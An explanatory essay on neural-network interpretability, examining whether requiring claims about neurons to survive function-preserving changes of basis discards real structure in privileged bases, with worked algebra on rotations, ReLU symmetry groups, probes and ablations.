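# Does requiring reparameterization invariance discard real structure in a neural network's privileged bases?

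## What is a privileged basis, and what does it mean to reparameterize a network?

A privileged basis is a set of axes for describing a neural network's internal activity that the architecture, training procedure or data distinguishes from randomly chosen axes. The usual candidate has one axis per neuron. The idea comes from interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in that field have spent much of their effort examining what individual neurons respond to.

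We can often change a network's weights so that its neurons behave differently but its output stays the same for every input. Such a change is called a function-preserving reparameterization. Some researchers conclude that if it can eliminate a finding about a neuron, the finding may have been only about the particular weights used to represent the function. Others reply that real networks contain parts that single out the neurons, so a method that ignores neurons on principle discards real structure.

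### Layers, neurons and directions

A network computes its output through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, the vector x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a nonlinear function σ:

h = σ(Wx + b)

The part inside the brackets is the linear map (strictly, affine, because of the b). Each entry of its output is a weighted sum of the entries of x, plus a constant. In most networks σ is an elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each coordinate separately. The best-known example, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without σ, depth would add very little, because a product of matrices is another matrix and the whole stack would be equivalent to one layer.

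The vector h is the layer's activation vector for that input, and a neuron is one coordinate of it. A layer with 3,000 neurons therefore turns each input into a point in a 3,000-dimensional space. Writing down a point requires axes, and a basis is a choice of axes. In the neuron basis, the first axis is (1, 0, 0, …), the second is (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) calls this the "activation basis" and examines when analyzing a network's features along those axes is legitimate.

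A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, 0.6 times the activation of neuron 1 plus 0.8 times the activation of neuron 2 measures how far the activation vector extends along (0.6, 0.8). A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Directions often carry meaning when no single coordinate does. A standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to words, where the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man" works as a gender direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) takes the general view that each feature, roughly a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction, which may or may not coincide with a neuron.

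### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments in this dispute concern transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that most interpretability researchers now use. The model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding vector. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total that a series of blocks then adds to. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. A final matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token.

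The MLP is where the nonlinearity sits. It projects the stream vector x up into a hidden layer, typically four times as wide, applies an elementwise function such as GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), and projects the result back down into the stream:

a = σ(W_in x), then x becomes x + W_out a

The function σ acts on each entry of a separately. The entries of x aren't treated this way, because attention and MLP layers take their input from the stream through a matrix and add their output through another. (Normalization layers complicate this a little.) Elhage and his coauthors concluded that rotating the stream, along with every matrix connected to it, would leave the model's behavior exactly the same.

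The word "neuron" has more than one meaning. In the superposition paper, Elhage and colleagues use it only for coordinates in a privileged basis. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) use it for any unit of a model's hidden state. The broader meaning suits this question better, because calling a coordinate a neuron in the narrower sense already assumes that it is special. In an MLP, though, "neuron" nearly always means an entry of the vector a, just after the nonlinearity.

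### Rewriting a linear network

The algebra is simplest in a network with two layers and no σ at all. Its output is f(x) = W₂W₁x, and its hidden activation vector is h = W₁x. Take any invertible matrix A, replace W₁ with AW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. Then

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂(A⁻¹A)W₁x = W₂W₁x

The hidden vector has changed from h to Ah, but the output is the same. This also works for networks with biases. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the full version, in which the hidden bias b₁ becomes Ab₁ and the output bias doesn't change.

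Suppose, for example, that the hidden layer has two neurons, and that French text produces the activation vector (2, 0) while German text produces (0, 2). Anyone inspecting the network would report a French neuron and a German neuron. Now let A be a rotation by 45 degrees. French text gives (√2, √2) and German text gives (−√2, √2). The second neuron takes the same value for both languages, and the first distinguishes them only by its sign. Neither neuron now responds to only one language, but the next matrix undoes the rotation, so the network's outputs are unchanged. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) conclude that a single neuron in a linear network could represent any feature while the network computes the same thing.

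In the rotated network, projecting onto the direction (1/√2, 1/√2) gives 2 for French and 0 for German, as neuron 1 did before the rotation. A claim is invariant if it stays true, unchanged, when the network is reparameterized. For example, a claim about the length of an activation vector is invariant under rotation. A claim is covariant if it stays true provided that the direction it names moves along with the network. "This direction detects French" is covariant, but "Neuron 1 detects French" is neither invariant nor covariant if "neuron 1" means whatever is on the first axis.

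The rotation here is a special case of A that keeps all lengths and angles. Rotations are also called orthogonal changes of basis. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and shear, so a vector v used to read out a feature must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A, (A⁻¹)ᵀ, to give the same readings. For a rotation, the inverse transpose is A itself, which is one reason so much of the literature sticks to rotations.

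Zhao and colleagues define a functional symmetry as a change of parameters that preserves the output for every input, which is stricter than preserving the output on the training data or preserving the average error. A layer's symmetry group consists of the basis changes that the weights around it can compensate for, so that the network's output stays the same for every input. For the hidden layer of a linear network, the group contains every invertible matrix of the right size.

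A ReLU between the two matrices usually prevents the cancellation, because A⁻¹ is no longer next to A. In the example, German text arrives at the ReLU as (−√2, √2). The ReLU sets the first entry to zero, and the next matrix turns the resulting (0, √2) into (1, 1), which represents an even mixture of French and German, instead of the original (0, 2).

### Three things "privileged" can mean

Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" for cases where something in the architecture, such as a sparse activation function like ReLU, "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". In a transformer, they count tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having a privileged basis. The residual stream does not have one, and neither do the queries and keys that attention uses to compute its patterns, or the values it moves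 between positions. The definition combines a fact about the architecture with a guess about how it will affect the features learned in training. Researchers have since used the term for at least three different properties, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from switching between them.

Architectural privilege means that the network's operations treat the axes differently from other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Softmax Linear Units* that a coordinate-wise function like ReLU "breaks the symmetry" that the surrounding linear operations would otherwise have. One can check for architectural privilege without data, by reading the code and asking whether the same operation would give a different result in rotated coordinates.

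Statistical privilege means that training has made the activations or weights look different along the axes than along random directions, for instance by giving them more extreme values. Only measurement can establish this. Conceptual privilege means that the axes line up with properties people recognize, such as a curve in an image or the language of a sentence. Establishing this requires both measurement and labels from outside the network.

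None of these implies another. A freshly initialized MLP already has architectural privilege, though training has not yet shaped it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) allows for trained activations that cluster along the architecture's special axes, avoid them, or have no relation to them. The architecture also doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents a single concept. The softmax paper describes a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Such polysemantic neurons are common in the MLP layers where the architectural case for neurons as a privileged basis is strongest.

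Activations can also favor particular coordinates when the architecture gives no reason to expect it. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) measured unusually large values on particular coordinates of the stream, which the theory of the forward pass had not predicted. They were right to separate the question of why these values align with coordinates from the question of what the coordinates represent, because a coordinate can have a very large value without representing anything a person would recognize.

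Concepts can sit on axes with no help from either quarter. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, points out that one could rotate a word embedding until properties like singular versus plural and male versus female lie along its coordinates. The axes would then match concepts because an analyst had put them there. (If training itself puts a concept on an axis, that axis will of course be statistically unusual, at least in how well it tracks the concept. The entailment fails only in the general case.)

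We still have a reason to expect the three to occur together. Olah compares neurons to bytes. A processor that operates on bytes gives programmers a reason to keep related information within a byte, and an activation function that acts on neurons similarly makes the neuron directions convenient for representing features. This causal hypothesis is sensible, but other pressures can outweigh the incentive it describes. A network that needs to represent more features than it has neurons may do better by spreading them over shared neurons, and in the softmax paper Elhage and colleagues expect that a large enough gain from doing so will outweigh the incentive to align features with neurons.

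de Varda and colleagues divide the territory differently. They separate convergence, where the same axes recur in independently trained systems, from content, where an axis matches an interpretable feature, and they treat the two as independent. Content is conceptual privilege under another name. Convergence is a demanding kind of statistical privilege, since it requires separate training runs to arrive at the same axes, and a run could easily produce axes that are unusual and also unlike anyone else's.

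### The argument in three lines

With these terms in place, the case against neuron-level findings is short.

1. A claim about a model should hold for every network that computes the same function.
2. A change of basis can erase a finding about a neuron while leaving the function as it was.
3. So findings about neurons are not findings about the model.

Lines 1 and 2 are the premises, and their defenders state them with varying care. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, takes a strong position, that hidden activations are properties of "the network plus a choice of parameterization, not of the network." Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, makes a weaker claim. A statistic must be invariant if someone interprets it as a property of the model's function, and only changes of basis compatible with the architecture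 count. The main objections depend on these two conditions.

The objection from architecture challenges premise 2. The French and German neurons disappeared in a linear network, but an MLP's hidden layer is not linear. According to a lemma in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), the only linear changes that pass through an ordinary elementwise nonlinearity are reorderings and rescalings of the neurons. Such a change might move the French neuron to position 812 and double its values, but it would not erase the neuron. The objection does not apply to the residual stream, where premise 2 remains largely intact.

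The objection from training is to premise 1. Those who raise it accept that a rotated twin with identical outputs exists, but deny that the twin is the same model in every respect worth studying. Training produced one particular set of weights, and if it reliably affects the coordinates, that effect is a fact about the trained network even though it can't be detected from the input-output function. Appeals to sparsity are a version of this objection, at least where the twin really does exist. If most neurons are silent on most inputs, and a rotation spreads that activity over all of them, the objectors think something was visible in the original coordinates that isn't visible in the rotated ones. Much of the disagreement is over the word "model", which one side uses for a function and the other for a trained artifact.

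One can also accept both premises and reject the step to line 3. The rotation in the example erased the location of the French detector, but the covariant claim that some direction in the layer detects French still holds, so the original finding was at least partly about the model. However, this reply gives no reason to have started with neurons. De Varda and colleagues argue that if coordinates are fully arbitrary, studying single units recovers nothing that studying a random direction would not. If coordinates are privileged, they argue, analyses that ignore rotations by design miss part of what the network has learned. These analyses include the standard measures for comparing one model's representations with another's.

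## Why require that an interpretability claim survive a change of basis?

A change of basis works as a controlled experiment. Only the coordinates change, while the inputs and outputs stay the same, so if a measurement changes, the change in coordinates must be the cause. Karasan uses function-preserving reparameterizations in this way.

Rewritten networks also exist in practice. QuaRot, a compression method that Karasan cites, rotates a language model's residual stream and absorbs the rotation into the neighboring weights. Other compression tools rescale adjacent layers so that the changes cancel out. Two researchers could study the same model, one before such a step and one after, and disagree about its internals even though every output matched.

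### A precedent: flat and sharp minima

Machine learning researchers have already had this argument about the sharpness of minima. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, which measures error on the training data. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. A popular hypothesis is that networks at flat minima do better on new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that one can change the sharpness of a ReLU network without changing its function.

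Their method relies on the fact that ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α therefore leaves the output alone. Take the smallest possible case, f(x) = w₂ ReLU(w₁x), with one training example, x = 1, and a target of 1. For positive w₁ the squared error is

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²

The weights (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) give the same function and zero loss. The largest curvature of L at such a minimum is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. The pair (0.001, 1000) would make it larger still.

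Dinh and colleagues prove the general result that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent minimum that computes the same function but has an arbitrarily large maximum curvature. Defining flatness as the volume of the surrounding low-loss region also fails, because that volume is infinite at every minimum they consider and so can't distinguish between them. They conclude that flatness is of little use for predicting generalization unless one specifies the parametrization.

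"Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets" does not dispute that the flat minima found by ordinary training tend to generalize better, and its argument does not defeat one measure in use, which looks for sharpness within a random subspace. So a quantity can fail the invariance test and still track a property of trained networks.

Later researchers mostly repaired the measure of flatness instead of dropping it. Jacobsen and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Monge SAM*, changed how a flatness-seeking training method measures distance between weights, so that reparameterization no longer affects the method. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats equivalent weight settings as one point, defines flatness on the resulting space, and proves that this flatness is linked to generalization. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) credits Kristiadi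 and colleagues with the general lesson that invariance follows automatically if one states the rule for measuring distance and transforms it along with the weights, which is again covariance.

### Karasan's test on hidden activations

Karasan took the same logic from weights to activations. The measurement under test came from a pipeline that judges whether a passage retrieved for a language model contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Let X be the matrix of residual-stream activations for the passage, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and let A be the corresponding matrix for a known answer. A score T meets the criterion if

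T(XR, AR) = T(X, A)

for every rotation R that the architecture can absorb.

The pipeline estimates how many dimensions of X carry real structure, then measures how much of the answer lies within them. It estimates the number with column-permutation parallel analysis, which computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix S (the variances along the principal components), then shuffles each column of X independently and recomputes them. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's values but removes the correlations between coordinates. The procedure counts components from the largest down, stopping at the first whose variance does not exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled versions.

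The result of shuffling by column depends on the basis. Karasan proves that the shuffled covariance matrix is, on average, S with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. A rotation preserves the eigenvalues of S but changes its diagonal. For example, if data with two coordinates vary only along the first, with variance 2, shuffling that column reproduces the variance exactly. The real variance does not exceed the shuffled variance, so the count is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, every entry of S is 1, and its eigenvalues are still 2 and 0. But the shuffled matrices now average to the identity, so the real component has variance 2, compared with a shuffled benchmark near 1, and with enough tokens the count is 1.

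Karasan proves that no reference built from X alone, by shuffling or otherwise, can preserve the distribution of every coordinate, rotate consistently with the data, and still change the covariance. Because a rotation can turn any direction into a coordinate axis, a procedure that preserved the coordinate distributions in every basis would have to preserve the distribution along every direction. Those distributions together determine the full joint distribution, including its covariance. Any reference must therefore give up at least one of the three requirements. For example, Gaussian noise with the same total variance rotates consistently with the data but does not preserve the original coordinate distributions.

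The experiment covered five small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, SmolLM2 and Pythia families. Karasan tested each model on 50 questions from each of three datasets: FinanceBench (financial filings), QASPER (scientific papers) and HotpotQA (questions with supporting and distractor documents). Each question had one passage that contained the evidence and one that did not. Five rotations of each model gave 75 comparisons across the three datasets. On ten check prompts, the rotated models produced exactly the same tokens as the originals.

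In the median comparison, the component count changed for 79% of passages, and 26% of the decisions about whether the evidence was present flipped. Rerunning the analysis with a new random seed but no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions.

The pipeline also standardizes each coordinate, which depends on the basis too, so Karasan ran a version that only centered the data. In this version, a rotation cannot affect the eigenvalues of the real data, so only the shuffled reference could have caused the changes seen in 1,141 of 1,200 counts.

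Karasan also tried two scores built from inner products between activation vectors, which rotations preserve. Rotation changed these scores by less than one part in ten million, and they separated the two kinds of passage about as well as the original score. Their median AUROCs (the probability of ranking a passage with evidence above one without it) were 0.697 and 0.712, against 0.703 for the original, so depending on the coordinates gave the original score no advantage in this pipeline.

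The counts usually shifted only slightly, by a median of 2 from an original median of 39, and Karasan did not recalibrate the decision thresholds after each rotation. The test was also in the residual stream, where the architecture does the least to privilege individual coordinates, so it provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

One result gives the other side some support. Across 7,500 rotated passages, the count fell 5,025 times and rose only 1,238 times. Karasan attributes this to the rotations used, which tend to spread out activity concentrated on particular coordinates. But that explanation assumes the activity was concentrated to begin with. If the trained basis were just another random basis, we would expect the count to rise about as often as it fell.

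### Angles and probes

How much the standard rules out depends on which changes of basis it covers. For example, cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two activation vectors are, divides their inner product uᵀv by their lengths. If every activation h becomes Dh, the inner product becomes uᵀDᵀDv, which equals uᵀv for all u and v only when D is a rotation or reflection. If D instead adds the second coordinate to the first, the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine similarity goes from 0 to 0.71.

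In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted such matrices into small trained networks and adjusted the final classifier to compensate. The average similarity between two inputs changed by 0.13 in a network for handwritten digits and by 0.05 in one for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Cain then varied how unevenly the matrix stretched the space. When it stretched every direction equally, similarities stayed the same. When the greatest stretch was 20 times the least, 37% of the photographs had a different nearest neighbor, though the network's predictions were identical.

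However, Cain compensates only on the output side. If h comes out of a ReLU, rewriting the weights before it generally cannot produce Dh, so the altered network needs an extra matrix between the ReLU and the classifier. Someone who restricts the standard to rewritings within the same architecture could reasonably exclude this network.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) avoid this difficulty by deriving the change of basis from the models' behavior. Suppose two models give the same output scores for every input, and each computes those scores by multiplying its final hidden state by a matrix. If the hidden states have the same dimension and span their space, and the matrices have full rank, then exactly one invertible linear map takes the first model's final states to the second's. If the output layers have biases, the map can also include a constant shift, which makes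 it affine.

Lee and Kondor apply this to probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. If an affine map g takes h to h′, the probe f becomes f′ = f ∘ g⁻¹, and

f′(h′(x)) = f(h(x))

The probe changes but its scores do not, so the probe is covariant rather than invariant. This requires the family of permitted probes to contain the changed probe f′ whenever it contains f. Lee and Kondor prove that the only nonzero finite-dimensional linear spaces of continuous probes with this property are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as the degree-1 case.

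Probes that may use only a few coordinates are not invariant to a change of basis. In a synthetic test with 20 random affine maps, a full quadratic probe's scores before and after transformation matched to within about 10⁻¹¹. A sparse probe limited to the same 50 terms before and after the map fell to an R² of −18.3, far worse than always predicting the mean. Fixing the 50 terms nearly guarantees this drop. The result therefore shows that sparsity depends on the basis, but leaves open whether the original basis was a good one in which to look for it. The theorem about hidden states also covers only the last layer, and Lee and Kondor expect that the symmetries of middle layers may differ.

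The choice between rotations and arbitrary invertible matrices therefore matters a great deal for some measurements and not at all for others:

| Measurement of a layer's activations | After a rotation | After any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions the activations span | Same | Same |
| Whether a linear probe can separate two classes | Same | Same |
| Lengths, cosine similarities, covariance eigenvalues | Same | Can change |
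| Component count from column shuffling | Can change | Can change |
| Which neuron responds most to French | Can change | Can change |

Requiring invariance still leaves plenty to study. Zhao and colleagues show that any invertible matrix can transform an attention head's query-key space without changing what the head computes. The individual query and key coordinates are therefore arbitrary, but the product of the two weight matrices stays the same. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) characterizes heads by quantities of this kind, and *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes reformulating a transformer's states, attention and optimization entirely in invariant terms.

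Going that far risks missing whatever the chosen invariants leave out. In a related proposal, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) want to define interpretability through a set of symmetries, though theirs mostly concern the match between a model and its human user, not changes of hidden basis. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply in *Position* that structure which affects a model's behavior may go unnoticed if it does not respect the chosen symmetries.

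### What an ablation can establish

Causal experiments seem to avoid this problem because they measure a network's output, which a change of basis does not alter. In an ablation, for example, researchers remove part of the network and record how the output changes.

There is good evidence for this at the level of attention heads. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c changes nothing the head does, but it rescales the gradients of the loss with respect to those weights. Engineers use such gradients to decide which heads to prune. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, compared gradient rankings before and after rescaling in 66 tests on text classifiers. In the median test, the two lists of top three heads had only one head in common. In the worst case, pruning the same model by the two rankings left it with 50.92% accuracy in one version and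 94.84% in the other. (The public models Kim examined were nearly balanced to begin with, so a gap this large is unlikely unless someone has rescaled the weights.)

Ranking the heads by ablation gave the same top three in all 66 tests. Kim also found that balancing the weights before taking gradients led to the same pruning choices in both versions, but that those choices could still reduce accuracy, so a measurement can pass the invariance test without being useful.

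Ablation passed because rescaling changes a head's internal weights but not its contribution, so the head is still the same object afterward. Individual units in a rotated layer are a harder case, since "unit 1" refers to a different direction after the rotation.

Take a layer with activations h = (x₁, x₂) and an output y = h₁. Zeroing unit 1 gives y = 0 for every input. Now rotate the layer by 45 degrees, as with the French and German neurons. The activations become

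h′ = ((x₁ − x₂)/√2, (x₁ + x₂)/√2)

and the next layer computes y = (h′₁ + h′₂)/√2, which is still x₁. Zeroing unit 1 this time removes only the first term:

y = h′₂/√2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the ablation takes the output from 3 to 0 before the rotation, but from 3 to 2 after it. The second result is also misleading because it depends on x₂, which the network's function ignores. The two rotated units carry x₂ with opposite signs, so it normally cancels, but zeroing one unit leaves the other's x₂ term in the output.

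To repeat the original experiment, we have to remove the direction that used to be the first axis. The rotation has moved it to u = (1, 1)/√2. The activation along u is u·h′ = x₁, and subtracting that part leaves

h′ − x₁u = (−x₂/√2, x₂/√2)

The next layer adds these two entries and gets y = 0, as before. The causal claim is therefore covariant, and we lose only the claim that this direction is a coordinate axis.

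For a general invertible matrix A, we need more than the direction. Let e be the vector with a 1 for the chosen neuron and 0 elsewhere. Zeroing the neuron multiplies h by I − eeᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. In the new coordinates, h′ = Ah, the same operation means undoing A, zeroing the neuron, and applying A again:

h′ → A(I − eeᵀ)A⁻¹h′ = h′ − v(w·h′), where v = Ae and w = (A⁻¹)ᵀe

The vector v is the direction we remove, and w is the readout that determines how much of it to remove. For a rotation, v and w are equal and the formula reduces to the subtraction above. For most other matrices, they point in different directions and the operation is an oblique projection, which moves each activation vector along v instead of perpendicularly until the readout w gives zero.

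A change of basis that adds the second coordinate to the first gives h′ = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), and the next layer recovers the output as y = h′₁ − h′₂. The old first axis is still v = (1, 0), but the readout is w = (1, −1). The oblique projection subtracts x₁ from the first coordinate, leaving (x₂, x₂) and an output of 0. Removing v by perpendicular projection instead zeros the first coordinate and gives y = −x₂. So specifying the direction to ablate is enough if only rotations are allowed, but under general changes of basis one must also specify the readout.

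Even whether an intervention is called hard or soft depends on the coordinates. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) classes setting a neuron to zero as a hard intervention and replacing a group of units' computation with an affine map as a soft one. Reproducing the hard intervention in the rotated network requires a soft one.

An ablation can therefore show that a direction matters, but not that being an axis makes it special. In the rotated layer, zeroing either unit changes the output for most inputs, and so would removing almost any other direction. Joshi and colleagues use the theory of causal inference to identify a similar limit. In their example, if a model refuses more requests after its activations are changed, this supports the claim that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism,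 since other interventions might work just as well. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

A defender of neurons might require equivalent networks to also respond in the same way when we zero their units. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out formally that the reparameterizations preserving a model's answers to interventions are a subset of those preserving its ordinary outputs, provided that the interventional measurements refine the ordinary ones. By this stricter test, the rotated layer is not equivalent to the original, because zeroing unit 1 gives (x₁ + x₂)/2 in one and 0 in the other. The position is consistent, but choosing to preserve the effects of interventions on single units, rather than on single directions, already assumes that the units are the right things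 to intervene on.

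## Which changes of basis can a real network absorb?

Premise 2 holds for the hidden layer of a linear network, because the next matrix can undo any invertible change of basis. In a real network, whether the premise holds depends on what lies between the layer and the weights that would have to undo the change.

In *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), an online notebook, the statistician Cosma Shalizi compares the case of linear networks to the rotation problem in factor analysis, where a rotated set of underlying factors fits the data equally well. Shalizi's self-described hunch is that nonlinear networks have a similar problem. If so, unit 37 might represent a grandmother's face in one network, but no single unit would in other networks that compute the same function. Algebra can settle much of this question.

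### What can pass through a nonlinearity

Let z = W₁x + b₁ be a layer's pre-activations, the numbers that enter the nonlinearity, so that h = σ(z). To change basis, we multiply W₁ and b₁ by an invertible matrix A, which turns z into Az. The next matrix, W₂, can compensate if there is an invertible matrix B such that

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z

The activations then change from h to Bh, and replacing W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ restores the output. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues call the set of all such A the intertwiner group of σ. The set is a mathematical group because reversing one of these changes, or making two in a row, gives another of the same kind.

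The group depends on the nonlinearity:

| Nonlinearity | Permitted A | Resulting B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (a linear layer) | Any invertible matrix | A |
| Sigmoid | Reorderings of the neurons | A |
| GELU | Reorderings | A |
| ReLU | Reorderings, with a positive scale factor for each neuron | A |
| Polynomial xᵈ, with d at least 2 | Reorderings, with a nonzero scale factor for each neuron | A with each entry raised to the power d |

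In the polynomial case, A and B can differ. If σ squares its input, for example, tripling a neuron's pre-activation multiplies its activation by nine. (The sigmoid row assumes that only the next matrix compensates. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) for a sigmoid, flipping a neuron's sign also works if the next layer's bias may change.)

The ReLU case takes two steps to derive. Suppose ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every z, and let eⱼ be the vector with a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

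1. Set z = −eⱼ. The right side is zero, so the left side, ReLU(−Aeⱼ), must be zero too. Column j of A therefore has no negative entries, and the same goes for every other column.
2. Suppose that row i of A has two positive entries, aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ. Set z = eⱼ − teₖ, where t is zero or more. ReLU(z) is then eⱼ whatever the value of t, so the right side is constant. But entry i of the left side is ReLU(aᵢⱼ − taᵢₖ), which falls from aᵢⱼ to 0 as t grows. This is a contradiction, so no row has more than one positive entry.

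Since A is invertible, each row has exactly one positive entry, and those entries lie in different columns. So A = PD, where D multiplies each neuron by a positive number and P reorders the neurons. Every such matrix works, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for positive c.

A similar argument covers almost any elementwise nonlinearity. Godfrey and colleagues differentiate both sides of σ(Az) = Bσ(z) and get

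σ′((Az)ᵢ) aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ σ′(zⱼ)

The right side depends only on zⱼ. If row i of A had a second nonzero entry, the left side would also vary with another pre-activation, unless σ′ were constant, which would make σ a straight line. So A can only reorder and rescale coordinates if σ isn't a straight line and is differentiable at all but finitely many points.

The choice of activation function σ determines which scale factors are allowed. GELU looks much like ReLU but allows no factor except 1. For standard normal pre-activations, the typical gap between GELU(λz) and λGELU(z) is about 0.127λ when λ is large.

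### A rotation that no later layer can undo

The French and German example showed only that the reverse rotation can't repair a rotation made before a ReLU. Some other matrix might have worked, but for other inputs no repair is possible.

ReLU maps the pre-activations (−1, 1) to (0, 1). Rotating the pre-activations by 45 degrees first gives (−√2, 0), which ReLU maps to (0, 0). A linear map sends (0, 0) to itself, so it cannot recover (0, 1).

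Adding a bias doesn't help. Pre-activations of (0, 0) also give (0, 0) after the rotation and ReLU, and the original layer gave (0, 0) for them too. A repair would have to send (0, 0) to both (0, 1) and (0, 0), which no function can do, because the rotated layer has lost information that the original layer kept.

Godfrey and colleagues checked the prediction on a small CIFAR-10 image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They transformed the pre-activations of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation was a random reordering and rescaling than when it was a random rotation. This shows that the difference matters on real data, but it is a weaker test than the algebra because the retrained layers can adapt to the images in the dataset without reproducing the old function for every possible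 input.

### Recovering the neurons from the group

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the ReLU group determines the neuron axes. A half-axis is the set of points where one neuron is positive and the others are zero. The ReLU group consists of exactly the invertible matrices that map the set of half-axes to itself. If the group maps a finite set of rays (half-lines from the origin) to itself, every ray in that set lies along a coordinate axis, in the positive or negative direction.

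For example, doubling the first neuron moves the ray through (1, 1) to the ray through (2, 1), and tripling it moves the ray to the one through (3, 1). Larger factors keep producing new rays, so no finite set can contain them all. Rescaling leaves a half-axis where it is, though, and reordering moves it onto another half-axis. Someone who knew only which linear changes the layer permits could therefore identify the neurons' directions without seeing the coordinates a programmer had used to store them.

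This proof establishes only architectural privilege, not that individual neurons are meaningful, though Godfrey and colleagues suggest it as a justification for studying single neurons and report interpretability experiments in support. It also relies on rescaling. The GELU group contains only reorderings, of which there are finitely many, so the ray through (1, 1) satisfies the finiteness condition just as a half-axis does. We therefore can't identify the axes from the group in the same way, even though a GELU layer permits fewer changes than a ReLU layer. Premise 2 depends on whether a permitted change can mix neurons, which neither layer allows.

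### Rewritings beyond the intertwiner group

The intertwiner group doesn't contain every function-preserving rewriting. Its definition requires B to work for every possible z and every next layer, and it keeps the number of neurons fixed. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalog a wider range of rewritings for networks with one hidden layer. They prove that these affect the hidden features (each neuron's activations across a set of inputs) through only three operations and their inverses:

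- Addition puts in new neurons whose effects on the output cancel, or whose output weights are zero.
- Duplication copies a neuron and divides its output weight among the copies. For example, an output weight of 6 might become 2 and 4, or 10 and −4.
- Scaling multiplies a neuron's activations by a nonzero number, and the output weight compensates.

None of these replaces neurons with weighted mixtures of neurons. But a sequence of them can still remove a neuron that a researcher has described. Consider a network with two inputs and three neurons:

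f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The three pre-activations here sum to zero, so reversing the sign of all three leaves f unchanged. At x = (1, 1), the activations are (1, 1, 0) before the reversal and (0, 0, 2) after it, and both sum to 2. A neuron that fired when x₁ was positive now fires when x₁ is negative. GELU satisfies the same identity, so the example also works with GELU. An exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence in a trained network, but a network with spare neurons can use them to supply the missing linear term.

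In the example, the boundary at which each neuron switches on or off stays the same. For ReLU, Theiss and colleagues define a neuron's parameter class as all nonzero multiples of the vector formed by its incoming weights and bias. Two neurons with nonzero incoming weights are in the same class if they switch at the same boundary, even if they fire on opposite sides of it. A class's total effect is the sum, over its neurons, of each neuron's output weights multiplied by the length of its incoming vector. If the total isn't zero, the class is essential, and every network that the catalog counts as equivalent must have at least one neuron in that class.

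In the example, the boundaries x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0 are all essential. A claim that some neuron divides inputs at x₁ = 0 would stay true under any of these rewritings, but a claim about which side it fires on might not. For some other nonlinearities, including tanh, equivalent networks share more. With these nonlinearities, each feature of a network with as few neurons as possible appears, up to scale, in every equivalent network.

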